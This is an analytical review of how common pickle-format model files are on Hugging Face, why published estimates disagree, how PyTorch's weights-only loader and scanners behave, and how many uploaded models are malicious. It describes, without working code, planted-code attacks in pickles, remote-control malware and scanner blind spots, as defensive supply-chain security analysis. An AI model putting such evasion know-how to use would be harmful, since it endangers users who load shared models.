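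Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) provide the closest thing to a recent breakdown by library in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. They searched GitHub for code that mentions any of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. After excluding tests and non-Python code, they had 817 projects. Of these, 332 used the flagged model with Transformers, 44 with Ultralytics (the library for current YOLO models), six with flair, five with joblib and three with Sentence Transformers.

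These figures count projects that use models Protect AI has flagged, and it flags models for dangers besides pickle. They therefore can't show how many YOLO or flair models are pickles. They also leave out pickles that Protect AI didn't flag, which probably explains the low number for Sentence Transformers, whose models are among the most downloaded on the hub.

### flair, pyannote and YOLO

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless pickled models to test a loader they had written. They reviewed 400 popular pickle models whose documentation points users to a particular library, and chose 16 libraries that define their own model classes. For those libraries, they gathered models with at least 100 downloads a month. Because they included only pickle models, the sample can't be used to estimate how common pickle is in any library, but it does show what the files contain.

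In tests, PyTorch's weights-only loader opened every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four.

| Library | What its models do | Models in the sample | Different functions and classes imported | Opened by the weights-only loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | label words in a text | 18 | 34 | 0 |
| pyannote | work out who is speaking when | 14 | 18 | 0 |
| YOLOv5 | find objects in images | 12 | 28 | 0 |
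| Ultralytics (newer YOLO models) | find objects in images | 51 | 63 | 0 |
| Sentence Transformers | turn text into lists of numbers | 76 | 5 | 76 |
| HuggingSound | transcribe speech | 17 | 3 | 17 |
| Ten others | various | 64 | 3 or 4 | 64 |

A plain state dict needs about three imports: one to build the table of names, one to rebuild each tensor, and one for the type of number. The files from flair, pyannote and the two YOLO libraries import many more because they contain whole Python objects. For example, loading a YOLO file recreates the detector's layers as objects. Qin and colleagues found that the pickle of an official YOLO11 model also looks up the function that runs the detection layer.

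The 51 Ultralytics files come from 11 repositories. One official repository supplied 15 of them and a single user's collection supplied 16, so the sample covers far fewer publishers than models.

People still publish new YOLO models as pickles. In Qin and colleagues' survey of recent popular repositories, Hugging Face's scanner labelled 21 pickles unsafe, and most of them (at least 11) were harmless fine-tuned YOLO models. Nguyen and colleagues found 100 models fine-tuned directly from the official YOLO11 repository, but they don't report the formats.

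Some of the objects in these files are not needed after training. Kellas and colleagues wrote a loader that allows the classes a library's source code calls for. It replaces anything else with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the model's code uses the placeholder. With this loader, 17 of the 18 flair models and 10 of the 14 pyannote models still worked and gave the same results on test data as before. In 12 of the flair models, the placeholders replaced training leftovers, such as optimizer data and paths to output files.

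The loader did worse with YOLO, opening 4 of the 12 YOLOv5 files and 15 of the 51 newer ones. The failures came from inconsistent class names. A file may refer to a class as `models.common.Conv` when its name in the library is `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. A state dict avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to the model's classes.

Some recent scientific models also store Python objects, although the evidence is limited to individual cases. Qin and colleagues describe a weather model from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, whose pickle stores instructions for building some of its layers. Another model, BoltzGen, which designs proteins and had about 600,000 downloads a month, has a pickle that includes part of a tool for averaging measurements.

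### scikit-learn

The evidence on scikit-learn is limited to a few counts from 2023 and 2024, and none of them counts scikit-learn models separately. In the 2024 study by Casey and colleagues, joblib files and plain pickles together made up only 2.4% of the model files in the most downloaded repositories. Many people use scikit-learn to train small models on their own tabular data, so they have less reason to download other people's models.

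Scikit-learn models could still be common in the rest of the hub. Zhao and colleagues counted 26,696 models with `.joblib`, `.pkl` and similar files. The number of scikit-learn models with those extensions can't be higher than that and is probably much lower, because people use the same extensions for many other things.

Casey and colleagues list joblib as a format that holds weights but not a model's architecture. This is hard to reconcile with how people use it, since a saved scikit-learn model normally contains the whole model object. Saving the whole object matters more for these models than for neural networks. A developer chooses a neural network's architecture before training, so the recipient can rebuild it from code and needs only the weights. A decision tree's structure comes from training, which determines how many branches there are and what each one tests.

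The main alternative to pickle made for scikit-learn is skops, whose loader refuses types it doesn't know unless the user approves them. Digregorio and colleagues found flaws that its developers would have to fix before users could rely on those checks. Nobody knows how many people use skops, because none of the surveys of the hub has a category for its files. People who only need a model's predictions can also export many scikit-learn models to ONNX, which stores structure and weights.

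### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning was one of Splunk's ten largest categories in 2023, but there is no newer count of the formats its models use. Stable-Baselines3, a popular library in this field, saves a model as a ZIP archive. The archive contains PyTorch `.pth` files and a JSON file in which some values are pickled Python objects encoded as text. Repositories often include both the archive and its unpacked contents.

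Surveys that go by file extension differ in which of these files they cover. Splunk's patterns match neither `.zip` nor `.pth`, Kellas and colleagues' rule matches only `.pth`, and Qin and colleagues check both. A scanner that identifies pickles by their first bytes would miss the ones encoded inside the JSON.

Surveys of popular repositories probably miss most of this category. Students in a Hugging Face course upload agents they have trained, such as one that lands a simulated spacecraft, and few other people have a reason to download them. A count of the whole hub could therefore include many pickles that a count of popular models mostly leaves out.

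### Older embedding and speech models

The weights-only loader opened all 76 Sentence Transformers models and all 17 HuggingSound models in the sample from Kellas and colleagues. Nothing in these files needs pickle, so converting them to another format would not require redesigning the models.

The sampled Sentence Transformers models had 204 million downloads in March 2025, more than the models from the other 15 libraries combined. But many users probably received a safetensors copy, because repositories in the sample can also contain safetensors files. One of the 76 is named `stsb-bert-tiny-safetensors`.

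The HuggingSound models, which transcribe speech in 16 languages, had 56.1 million downloads. One person uploaded all of them and could remove the pickles from the whole group. Newer speech models, including those in Nvidia's NeMo archives, can also contain pickle, but Qin and colleagues give no separate figure for them.

Some new models still use the old format. Nguyen and colleagues traced 24 models fine-tuned from one sentiment classifier, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Only four had moved to safetensors, and Nguyen and colleagues say the others inherited the `.bin` format.

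The `.bin` files probably reflect the version of Transformers that people were using rather than a format inherited from the original model, because a training program reads the original weights into memory and later writes a new file in its own default format. These models also all belong to one family, so the ratio of 4 in 24 is weak evidence about other fine-tuned classifiers.

### Image generators

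No survey shows how many image generators still ship as pickled `.ckpt` files. Kellas and colleagues classified the extension as "other", so their pickle figures leave out repositories whose only weights are in `.ckpt` files. Qin and colleagues included the extension in their search but reported only a combined total.

The limited evidence suggests that people have moved to safetensors, the default in Diffusers since 2023. In their 2025 study of developers' discussions, Casey and colleagues found frequent questions about using Stable Diffusion and LoRAs (small add-ons that adjust a larger model) in safetensors format. These discussions show that safetensors was in common use, but not what share of image models used it.

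Conversion is also fairly simple because generating images requires only the weights and the usual settings, not the training state that a `.ckpt` file often includes.

Add-ons for image generators may affect a count of repositories more than the generators themselves do. Ohayon and colleagues report over 36,000 add-ons on Hugging Face for one generator, FLUX.1-dev. If the people who made those add-ons had all chosen the same format, their choice would affect the count more than the choices of all the companies that publish generators.

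### Large language models

Well-known language models now ship mainly as safetensors. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which presents an encrypted version of the format, describes safetensors as the default for many state-of-the-art releases. Kellas and colleagues give Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. These examples don't measure how common safetensors is, but they include the base models for a great many fine-tuned copies.

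Some official releases still include a pickle copy of the weights. Meta's repository for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has safetensors files for Transformers and a folder named `original` with the weights in Meta's own PyTorch format, for people who run Meta's code instead. Because it contains both formats, the repository counts as mixed in a survey.

Fine-tuned copies of models often contain pickle because Transformers automatically adds a pickle file, `training_args.bin`. Kellas and colleagues found this file in an Arabic medical version of Llama 4, among others.

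Qin and colleagues examined a pickle file from one fine-tuned add-on. The file looks up two simple training settings, `IntervalStrategy.STEPS` and `SchedulerType.LINEAR`. The first makes the training program do something at a fixed interval of steps, and the second makes it lower the learning rate linearly. Qin and colleagues don't name the file, but it is probably a `training_args.bin`. Transformers stores these settings as Python objects, although a text file could convey the same information with the words "steps" and "linear".

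Ohayon and colleagues don't count these files, but a 2024 experiment by Casey and colleagues gives a hint of how common they are. Casey's team tried to load 8,058 PyTorch files and plant code in them, and failed with 412, or 5%, mainly because a library was missing or the wrong version. Their example is Accelerate, Hugging Face's library for training on several processors at once. Loading `training_args.bin` often requires Accelerate, while loading a plain table of weights does not.

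Some of the 412 files were therefore probably training settings. The share of settings files could be higher than 5%, because any whose libraries were already installed would have loaded normally. They would be easy to count properly, since they nearly always have the same name.

### What stands in the way of conversion?

Casey and colleagues compared what each format can store. They list safetensors as storing weights but not architecture, training state or shared tensors, and conclude that developers need new formats that are both safe and more flexible. Their list describes the format fairly, but most of these limits matter less for sharing a finished model than Casey and colleagues suggest.

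When a whole model is saved with pickle, the file stores only the names of the model's classes, so the recipient usually still needs the code that defines them. Ohayon and colleagues argue that saving the whole model is more convenient because the recipient doesn't need separate code. Pickle does spare the recipient from choosing the right class and filling in its settings. Transformers does this with `config.json`, so its models can use safetensors without losing anything the user needs.

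Some models still ship as pickle because they contain custom objects as well as weights. A flair model, for example, needs its list of possible labels, and safetensors has no natural place for such a list. A developer could put it in a JSON file, but someone would have to write code to convert each kind of object to text and back. That is a substantial job for a library with dozens of classes, and old models would need converting too.

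People who want to resume training have a reason to stay with `torch.save`, which uses pickle, because they need the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need that state. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. These are tensors, so safetensors could store them, but PyTorch puts them in nested dictionaries with other settings, which a developer would have to flatten first.

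Sharing a tensor between layers complicates saving a model as safetensors but doesn't prevent it. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the input and output layers share a tensor of 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376 numbers, about 31% of the model. A PyTorch file can store these numbers once, but safetensors requires a separate stretch of the file for each tensor name. The saving program must either write the numbers twice, which adds 154 MB at four bytes each, or write them once and rely on the loader to restore the link. The Transformers library restores it, but a library without this step could load a model with part of its weights missing.

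Some older programs accept only a pickle, or look for a file with a particular name. If a model's owner deletes that file, those programs break, even if the repository also has a safetensors copy. Casey and colleagues give backward compatibility as a reason to keep using `torch.save`. The owner of a YOLO or flair model can't fix this until the library's developers release a loader that reads another format.

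The share of repositories with files that the weights-only loader refuses is a rough guide to how many models these obstacles hold back. In March 2025, the loader would have refused at least one file in 15% of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues checked. The other 85% contained only tensors and simple values that the loader accepts, so their weights could have moved to safetensors, although some may have had to wait for software that could load that format.

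Probably fewer than 15% of the repositories had weights that depended on Python objects. A repository counted toward the 15% if the loader refused any of its files, even one without weights, such as `training_args.bin`. Many of the refused functions and classes came from Transformers, which fits this explanation. The loader refused 38% of the models in the 252-model sample, but the researchers had deliberately looked for libraries with their own model classes, so the 15% figure is a better guide to popular pickle-only repositories.

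## Why do published percentages disagree?

Published estimates of how common pickle is on Hugging Face range from 9.3% to 83.5%, largely because researchers counted different things in different sets of repositories. Pickle's share has also fallen since 2023, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures, because no two of them differ only in date.

### The main estimates side by side

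| Source and date | Sampling frame | Unit of count | What counts | How they identified it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk, March 2023 | files matching ten name patterns, none for safetensors | files | PyTorch and pickle | file name | 83.5% |
| Splunk, March 2023 | about 148,000 models and datasets | repositories | PyTorch and pickle | file name | about 60% |
| Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, March 2024 | 4,023 most downloaded repositories | files | everything but safetensors | file's bytes | 59% |
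| Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, March 2024 | 4,023 most downloaded repositories | files | pickle family | file's bytes | 38% |
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | 705,991 accessible repositories | format entries | pickle family | extension | 55% |
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | 572,933 non-empty repositories | repositories | pickle family | extension | 59% to 63% |
| Kellas and colleagues, March 2025 | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | repositories | any pickle-family file | extension | 44.9% |
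| Kellas and colleagues, March 2025 | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | repositories | pickle and no safetensors | extension | about 27% |
| Qin and colleagues, mid-2026 | 10,023 repositories created July 2025 to June 2026, with over 1,000 monthly downloads | repositories | any file that needs pickle to load | extension, then scan results and loading tests | 9.3% |

Four of the five studies appear twice because their data support two answers. These pairs best show how much a choice of method matters, since the hub and date stay the same. Counting repositories instead of files lowers Splunk's figure from 83.5% to about 60%. Dropping ONNX, NumPy and HDF5 from the definition of "unsafe" lowers the March 2024 figure from 59% to 38%, and leaving out repositories that also have safetensors lowers the March 2025 figure from 44.9% to about 27%. Switching from format entries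 to non-empty repositories changes the July 2024 figure the least, adding 4 to 8 percentage points.

In two studies, pickle's share was around 60% in July 2024 and 44.9% eight months later, but the first figure covers the whole hub and the second about 1% of it. The difference could come from the date, the coverage or both.

Later papers often quote such figures together without their units. Applegate and Kellas, for example, put the 80% estimate for 2023 beside the 2.1 billion monthly downloads for March 2025. The first is probably a share of files and the second is a number of downloads, so comparing them doesn't show whether pickle became more or less common.

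### How much can the choices alone change?

An invented hub makes it possible to hold everything else still. Suppose it has 1,000 repositories:

- 300 have no weights.
- 400 have only safetensors, with four files each.
- 150 have only pickle, with one file each.
- 100 are mixed, with one file in each format.
- 50 have only GGUF, with six files each.

That makes 2,250 model files, of which 250 are pickle. Suppose also that the mixed repositories get 60% of all downloads and the pickle-only ones 15%.

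| What someone measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Files in pickle | 250 of 2,250 | 11% |
| Repositories with only pickle | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| Files in any format but safetensors | 550 of 2,250 | 24% |
| Repositories with pickle | 250 of 1,000 | 25% |
| Format entries for pickle | 250 of 800 | 31% |
| Repositories with pickle, among those with weights | 250 of 700 | 36% |
| Downloads from repositories with pickle | 60% + 15% | 75% |
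| Files in pickle, if the search omits safetensors and GGUF | 250 of 250 | 100% |

All eight results are correct, and someone could report most of them as "the share of models that use pickle". The 75% figure is the easiest to misread because most programs that load a model from a mixed repository take the safetensors copy. The share of downloads that include a pickle could therefore be as low as 15%.

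Small changes in the software people use can also change some of these percentages a lot. If the 400 safetensors repositories stored their weights in one large file each instead of four, the hub would have 1,050 model files and pickle's share of files would rise from 11% to 24%, while its share of repositories would stay at 25%.

Suppose instead that those 400 repositories each contained a pickled `training_args.bin` file. Pickle would be in 650 of the 1,000 repositories (65%) and in 93% of those with weights, but the number of repositories with pickled weights would still be 250.

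### Popular repositories

Researchers who want to know which models people load usually set a minimum number of downloads. This favours older models, because people have had time to build them into programs that request them every day. Older models are also more likely to have a pickle file. None of the studies in the table gives the ages of all the repositories above its cut-off, so the size of this bias is unknown.

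Suppose downloads in the invented hub are spread evenly within each group. Each mixed repository then gets 0.6% of the hub's downloads, each pickle-only repository gets 0.1%, and the safetensors and GGUF repositories average less than 0.06%. A survey limited to repositories with at least 0.1% of downloads would find pickle in all of them, although only a quarter of the hub's repositories contain it. Downloads on a real hub vary much more within each group, so the distortion would be smaller.

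The measure of popularity matters too. Hugging Face users can "like" a model, and Wu and colleagues found that ranking their 66,909 models by likes gave a rather different order from ranking them by downloads, with a correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean the same order).

Ranking models by likes rather than downloads also changes the mix of formats. When Wu and colleagues ranked models by likes, 14.7% of the top tenth were quantized (compressed by storing each number less precisely), compared with 31.1% of the bottom 80%. The difference was negligible when they ranked by downloads. Many quantized models are GGUF files, so a cut-off based on likes would probably remove a disproportionate number of GGUF repositories. That would raise the shares of both pickle and safetensors.

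### The whole hub

Counting every repository avoids the bias towards popular models, but the resulting percentage mostly describes models that few people use. After Wu and colleagues removed the newest and smallest repositories, 93% of the rest still had fewer than two likes.

A few prolific uploaders can have a large effect on such a count. Splunk found that some had published over 1,000 pickle or PyTorch models each. If one of them updates a training script to save safetensors, their next thousand repositories may use that format instead.

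Percentages can also differ because of how copies are counted. *Public Git Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of source code from GitHub, warns that different repositories contain duplicate files. Model hubs have duplicates too. The 14 pyannote models that Kellas and colleagues tested include `pyannote/segmentation-3.0` and four models with almost the same name from other accounts, which are probably copies. Someone estimating how many files a scanner must check needs to count all five, but someone studying developers' choices may want to count only the original.

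Empty repositories affect pickle's share much more in the July 2024 count than in a survey of popular models. Leaving them out raised the share by about 11 or 12 percentage points in that count, but would raise it from 44.9% to at most 46.7% in the March 2025 survey of popular repositories.

### Old and new repositories

A sample can also over-represent one period. Casey and colleagues sampled old repositories, so they missed people who started new ones with safetensors. Qin and colleagues surveyed only new repositories from a single year.

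Even a short minimum age for models can exclude much of a fast-growing hub from a study. Wu and colleagues required models to be at least six months old so that they would have had time to attract users, and this excluded 27% of the hub.

Sorting repositories by age is also hard, because Hugging Face gave all its older repositories a placeholder creation date of 2 March 2022. According to Casey and colleagues, some of them date back to 2019.

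The placeholder doesn't matter if researchers only need to check whether a repository was created before September 2022. But it would create a huge false peak in March 2022 on a chart of new repositories by month, and researchers couldn't use the field to compare models from 2019 with models from 2021.

*Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) dated old repositories by their first commit. This method is better but still imperfect, since an owner can rewrite a repository's Git history or replace its weights years later. To find out when people stopped uploading pickles, a researcher would need the date of the commit that added each pickle file.

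### Repositories that drop out

Scans by outsiders miss private repositories, and many also miss gated ones, whose owners require users to request access or accept conditions. Zhao and colleagues excluded 55,008 repositories with restricted access, about 7% of the models they listed. Pickle was in 48% to 51% of the accessible repositories. The share for all 760,999 could be anywhere from 44%, if none of the restricted repositories had pickle, to 55%, if all of them did.

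Neither extreme is likely, but the 7% of repositories that are gated aren't a random sample of the hub. They include some of the best-known language models, such as Meta's Llama series. Studies don't always make clear how they handled gated repositories. Wu and colleagues' final filter, for broken and restricted repositories, removed none of their 66,909 models. Llama models should have reached that stage, so the filter probably didn't detect gated repositories.

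Deleted repositories are a bigger problem for studies of change over time. Kellas and colleagues note that two of their 252 test models (under 1%) disappeared from Hugging Face soon after they finished their experiments, but losses add up over several years. If owners are more likely to delete old pickle repositories than other repositories, a researcher who reconstructs the 2023 hub from what still exists will underestimate how common pickle was.

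Past popularity is even harder to reconstruct. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) explains that Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads only for the past 30 days. The paper uses the company's internal weekly records, but it covers only models that were still public when the data was collected. Anyone without access to those records needs download figures saved in 2023 to find out which models passed 1,000 monthly downloads that year.

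### What would a comparable count report?

A repeatable count would start with a list of every public repository. The list needs an exact date because the hub changes quickly. Zhao and colleagues give totals for 6 July and 12 July 2024 that differ by 8,730 models. Growth has since sped up, and the totals from February and November 2026 imply a net gain of about 2,200 repositories a day.

For each repository, the list would include the file names, downloads, creation date and current Git commit. The commit identifies the exact version, so another researcher could check it even if the owner later removed the pickle. Kellas and colleagues recorded commits for all of their 252 test models except the two that disappeared. Wu and colleagues have shown that it is feasible to collect most of this information for the whole hub.

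With a full list, the researchers would not have to choose a single sampling frame. They could report the share for all repositories, for those with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and for those created in the past year, all measured on the same day and by the same rules. The differences between these figures would show how much the choice of frame changes the result, which nobody can work out from the existing studies.

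The researchers would also report separate figures for repositories, repositories with weights, files and downloads. They would divide repositories with pickled weights into two groups, those that also had safetensors and those that did not. They would need to say whether "pickle-only" means without safetensors or without any other format. A third group would be repositories whose only pickles contain something other than weights, such as training settings.

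File names are good enough for a first pass over millions of repositories, but some are misleading, so the researchers would then check the contents of a random sample. *Public Git Archive* recommends stratified random sampling (dividing the list into groups and drawing at random from each) to avoid the bias of choosing repositories by popularity.

Here, the natural groups are the repositories whose file names suggest pickle and those whose names don't. Suppose the first group makes up 30% of the hub, and the researchers check 2,000 repositories from each. They find pickle in 92% of the first sample and 1% of the second. The estimate for the hub is

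0.30 × 92% + 0.70 × 1% = 28.3%

The second sample is the only way to find pickles with unexpected names. Qin and colleagues carefully checked files with suspicious extensions but didn't test any others, so they couldn't estimate how many pickles they had missed.

For 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. Each group contributes to the standard error according to its share of the hub, W, the share with pickle in its sample, p, and the sample size, n:

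margin = 1.96 × √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With these numbers, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.30² × 0.92 × 0.08/2,000 + 0.70² × 0.01 × 0.99/2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. The result would be 28.3%, plus or minus 0.5 points. A simple random sample of 4,000 repositories would take the same amount of work and have a margin of 1.4 points. The stratified sample is more precise because grouping repositories by file name already classifies most of them correctly.

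Wu and colleagues checked their data by hand for 30 models, but a check that small is of limited use. Even if a random sample of 30 contained no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%.

A program could check 4,000 repositories without downloading the models in full, because it can usually request just a file's first few bytes and, for a ZIP archive, the table of contents at the end. It would need permission to do this for gated repositories. The margin of error doesn't account for repositories the researchers couldn't open, so they would need to state how many there were.

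## How much danger does a pickle count measure?

A pickle count measures how many files could run code when someone loads them. Far fewer would do so under PyTorch's current default settings, and very few contain malicious code. In March 2025, about 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle. Only about 4% had no safetensors copy and held a pickle that PyTorch's default loader refuses, so a user would have to turn off that protection to load it. The largest count of malware, from July 2024, works out to about one malicious pickle for every 4,400 to 4,800 repositories with pickle.

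### Files that could carry code

Any pickle can carry code, because its author can name functions for the loader to call. In 2024 Casey and colleagues tested this on the model files they had collected from the most downloaded repositories. They modified each file so that it would write "HACKED" to a new text file when someone loaded the model. This worked for 8,190 of the 8,604 pickles, or 95%.

The failures, mostly due to missing libraries, don't make the other 5% safer, because an attacker can write a new file without opening the original. In practice, every pickle belongs in this category.

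The researchers' published figure of 96% covers only the files they tried to alter, all in formats they had classed as unsafe, though they apply it to models on Hugging Face in general. It includes 1,901 ONNX files in which the code ran only because the researchers' own program executed it. They made all the changes to private copies. To alter a file on the hub, an attacker would need permission to change its repository. Otherwise, the attacker would have to persuade people to download an altered copy from somewhere else.

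### PyTorch's weights-only loader

Whether a hostile pickle runs depends on the program that opens it. PyTorch's developers rewrote the pickle interpreter for the weights-only loader so that a file can't import anything. The loader refuses any function or class outside a short permitted list.

The loader first appeared in PyTorch 1.13 in late 2022, but users had to turn it on with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and the loader became the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues date version 2.6 to November 2024, but PyTorch (2025) announced its release on 29 January 2025. The earlier date may refer to the nightly test builds, which got the new default first.

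PyTorch explained why its old default was unsafe by citing an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who had attacked large training runs, partly by planting code in model checkpoints. The intern attacked the company's own files from inside, so no scan of a public hub would have found the attack.

Under the new default, plain state dicts still load, but files that hold a whole model object fail. Files with NumPy arrays or special tensor types load only after the user adds the missing functions and classes to the permitted list.

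When the loader rejects a file, the error message lists two options, both meant only for users who trust the file's source. They can approve the named functions and classes, or load the file again with `weights_only=False`, which will probably work but can run any code in the file. Someone in a hurry may well choose the second option because it requires no knowledge of what the functions do.

### How many popular models does the loader refuse?

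Kellas and colleagues compared the functions and classes named in 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories with PyTorch's permitted list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one file named a function or class that the loader would refuse. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in March 2025, roughly a fifth of all downloads of popular pickle-only repositories.

The refused files referenced only 36 different functions and classes that weren't on the list. PyTorch's developers or users could therefore make many of these files load by adding them to the list. Each function or class would need a security review first, since an attacker could use anything on the list.

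Some libraries, such as flair, turn the loader off in their own loading functions, so people who follow flair's documentation get no protection from PyTorch's default. One of flair's models, `ner-english-fast`, finds names of people and places in English text and has had over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the file's operations and check them against flair's source code to establish that it was harmless, which few users would do.

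The 15.4% can be combined with the wider survey of popular repositories, in which 26.6% had pickle and no safetensors:

0.266 × 0.154 = 0.041, or about 4%

This is an estimate of how many popular repositories contain a file that a user with current PyTorch must either give up on or load without protection. It assumes that the less popular pickle-only repositories, which the researchers didn't check, are like the ones they checked. The estimate is too high if some of the refused files held only training settings, and it leaves out mixed repositories.

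With an older version of PyTorch, the relevant figure would be closer to 27%, because the loader would by default run any code in the pickle files from pickle-only repositories.

### Where the new default doesn't help

The default changed only in PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`. An unrestricted interpreter still loads a scikit-learn model saved with joblib, or a `.pkl` file opened with Python's pickle module. The test by Kellas and colleagues can't show this because it compared every file with PyTorch's list, regardless of which program would open it.

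PyTorch users can also override the default. A program that already sets `weights_only=False` keeps that setting after an upgrade. An environment variable, which is set outside the program, restores the old behaviour wherever the program doesn't specify a loader. A second variable forces every program to use the restricted loader, even those that set `weights_only=False`.

Old versions of PyTorch stay in use for years. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists version 1.13.1 as the package for bookworm, one of the Linux distribution's recent releases. That version has the restricted loader but doesn't use it by default. This example illustrates how slowly a new default can spread, but it doesn't measure the overall pace, because most people probably install PyTorch from other sources.

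The restricted loader has had serious flaws of its own. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws in open-source software, a malicious model could run commands through the loader in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Careful users who had switched it on by hand were therefore less safe than they thought. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw almost three months before the entry appeared in April 2025.

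A later flaw affected PyTorch versions before 2.10.0. According to *CVE-2026-24747* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and potentially run code. Debian lists its packages of versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable.

The loader is still a large improvement. Kellas and colleagues tried it on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for testing, and it stopped all of them. These models used known attacks, most of which relied on an unrestricted loader. The researchers know of no attack that uses only permitted functions, but they don't rule one out.

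PyTorch uses a restricted loader by default, but its *torch.load* documentation still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source. The project's security policy, copied in Debian's *SECURITY.md*, recommends running untrusted models in an isolated environment and describes safetensors as the safest format but also the most limited.

### How many models are malicious?

Zhao and colleagues scanned 705,991 repositories in 2024 and found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Many of the scanned repositories were empty or had no pickle. The rate for pickle alone is higher, with 76 malicious pickles, or one for every 4,400 to 4,800 repositories that contained pickle.

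Even the 91 includes some models that weren't attacks. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the code by hand and found that researchers had written some of it to show that an attack was possible. Intent can be hard to judge. One account had published ten models labeled as research, with a warning not to download them, but they connected to outside servers and would have given whoever ran those servers control of the user's computer.

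Casey and colleagues found a higher rate in the same year. They loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated container and recorded what each one did. Their program flagged 86 files, but 72 of these were harmless because they had only opened and closed a connection within the same computer. The other 14, about one in 930, were malicious. Nine of the 14 opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer. The other five look like experiments. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!".

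All nine dangerous files contained the same code with different server addresses. That code is almost line for line the same as the code Zhao and colleagues published from one of the ten "research" models. The two studies may therefore have counted some of the same files, and there are probably far fewer attackers than malicious models.

| Source | What they examined | What they counted | Number | Rate |
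|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 repositories | malicious models, including some demonstrations | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | about 336,000 to 363,000 repositories with pickle | malicious pickles, including some demonstrations | 76 | 1 in 4,400 to 4,800 |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 model files | malicious files, including apparent tests | 14 | 1 in 930 |
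| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 model files | files that gave an outsider control | 9 | 1 in 1,400 |

Malicious uploads may have been increasing. In Zhao and colleagues' data, more of the malicious models and datasets dated from the first half of 2024 than from any earlier half-year, and Kellas and colleagues cite the study as showing that the rate rose fivefold within a year. But there were only 100 such models and datasets, so one busy account could change the trend. A scan also finds only what is still online. The ten "research" models resembled one that the security firm JFrog had exposed earlier, and that model's account had disappeared by the time of the study. If the worst uploads tend to disappear after someone reports them, older periods will look safer than they were.

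### Why do scanning companies report much larger numbers?

Newer figures from Hugging Face's scanning partners are hundreds of times higher. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. If each model had its own repository, 3.7% of the repositories were flagged. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, that many repositories would contain about 180 malicious models.

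The difference comes mainly from what Protect AI counts. It flags anything that could execute code, whatever its purpose, because an attacker can make harmful code look innocent. That rule is sensible for warning users, but it means that the 51,700, like a pickle count, is a count of files that could do harm. It uses a stricter filter than a pickle count and also covers other formats, including SavedModel and Keras.

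An older Protect AI scan with the company's free tool, ModelScan, found 3,354 models that could run code among more than 400,000, or about 0.8%. The rise to 3.7% doesn't show that the danger grew, because the company had switched to a different scanner and kept adding new kinds of warning. The figures also depend on the list used. Nguyen, Le and Babar worked with 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, a third of the total reported nine months earlier. They may have left out models marked only as suspicious.

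Hugging Face's own scanner also produces many false alarms. Ohayon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on the hub are harmless. They don't show how they got this number, but readers can reconstruct it from data by Zhao and colleagues, whose main list of risky functions named in pickles has 3,853 entries. Of those, 3,775 (98%) are for `getattr`, a built-in Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Zhao and colleagues looked at how the pickles used it and found no malicious case.

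If the 98% comes from there, it describes mentions of functions in July 2024 rather than flagged files in 2026, but it still shows what most of the warnings are about. According to Ohayon and colleagues, the `training_args.bin` files that Transformers adds to repositories use `getattr`, so the number of warnings would rise whenever more people uploaded their training settings. Without `getattr`, only 78 mentions remain, close to the 76 malicious pickles that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, although one file can account for several mentions.

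### Malicious files that scanners miss

Scanners also miss malicious models, so the counts could be too low. Kellas and colleagues ran two scanners on their 84 malicious models. ModelScan missed 9, and the program that Casey and colleagues had used for their count missed 40. If that program missed the same share of malicious files on Hugging Face, where it found 14, the true number would be about 27.

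Casey and colleagues had tried to rule this out by inspecting 383 randomly chosen models by hand, and found nothing their program had missed. But when a random sample of n items contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 383 models that is 0.8%, which would allow for about 100 missed files, seven times as many as they found.

*Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face and the scanners there didn't flag it. The firm was presenting its own alternative, so it had an interest in showing the weakness, but its result agrees with those of Kellas and colleagues.

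Its alternative allows only functions on a list of known harmless ones. The firm built the list from 3,000 pickles in popular repositories, most of which used the same few functions. In its own tests, the scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. But a 1% false alarm rate across several hundred thousand repositories with pickle files would still produce several thousand false alarms, compared with the 76 malicious pickles that Zhao and colleagues found.

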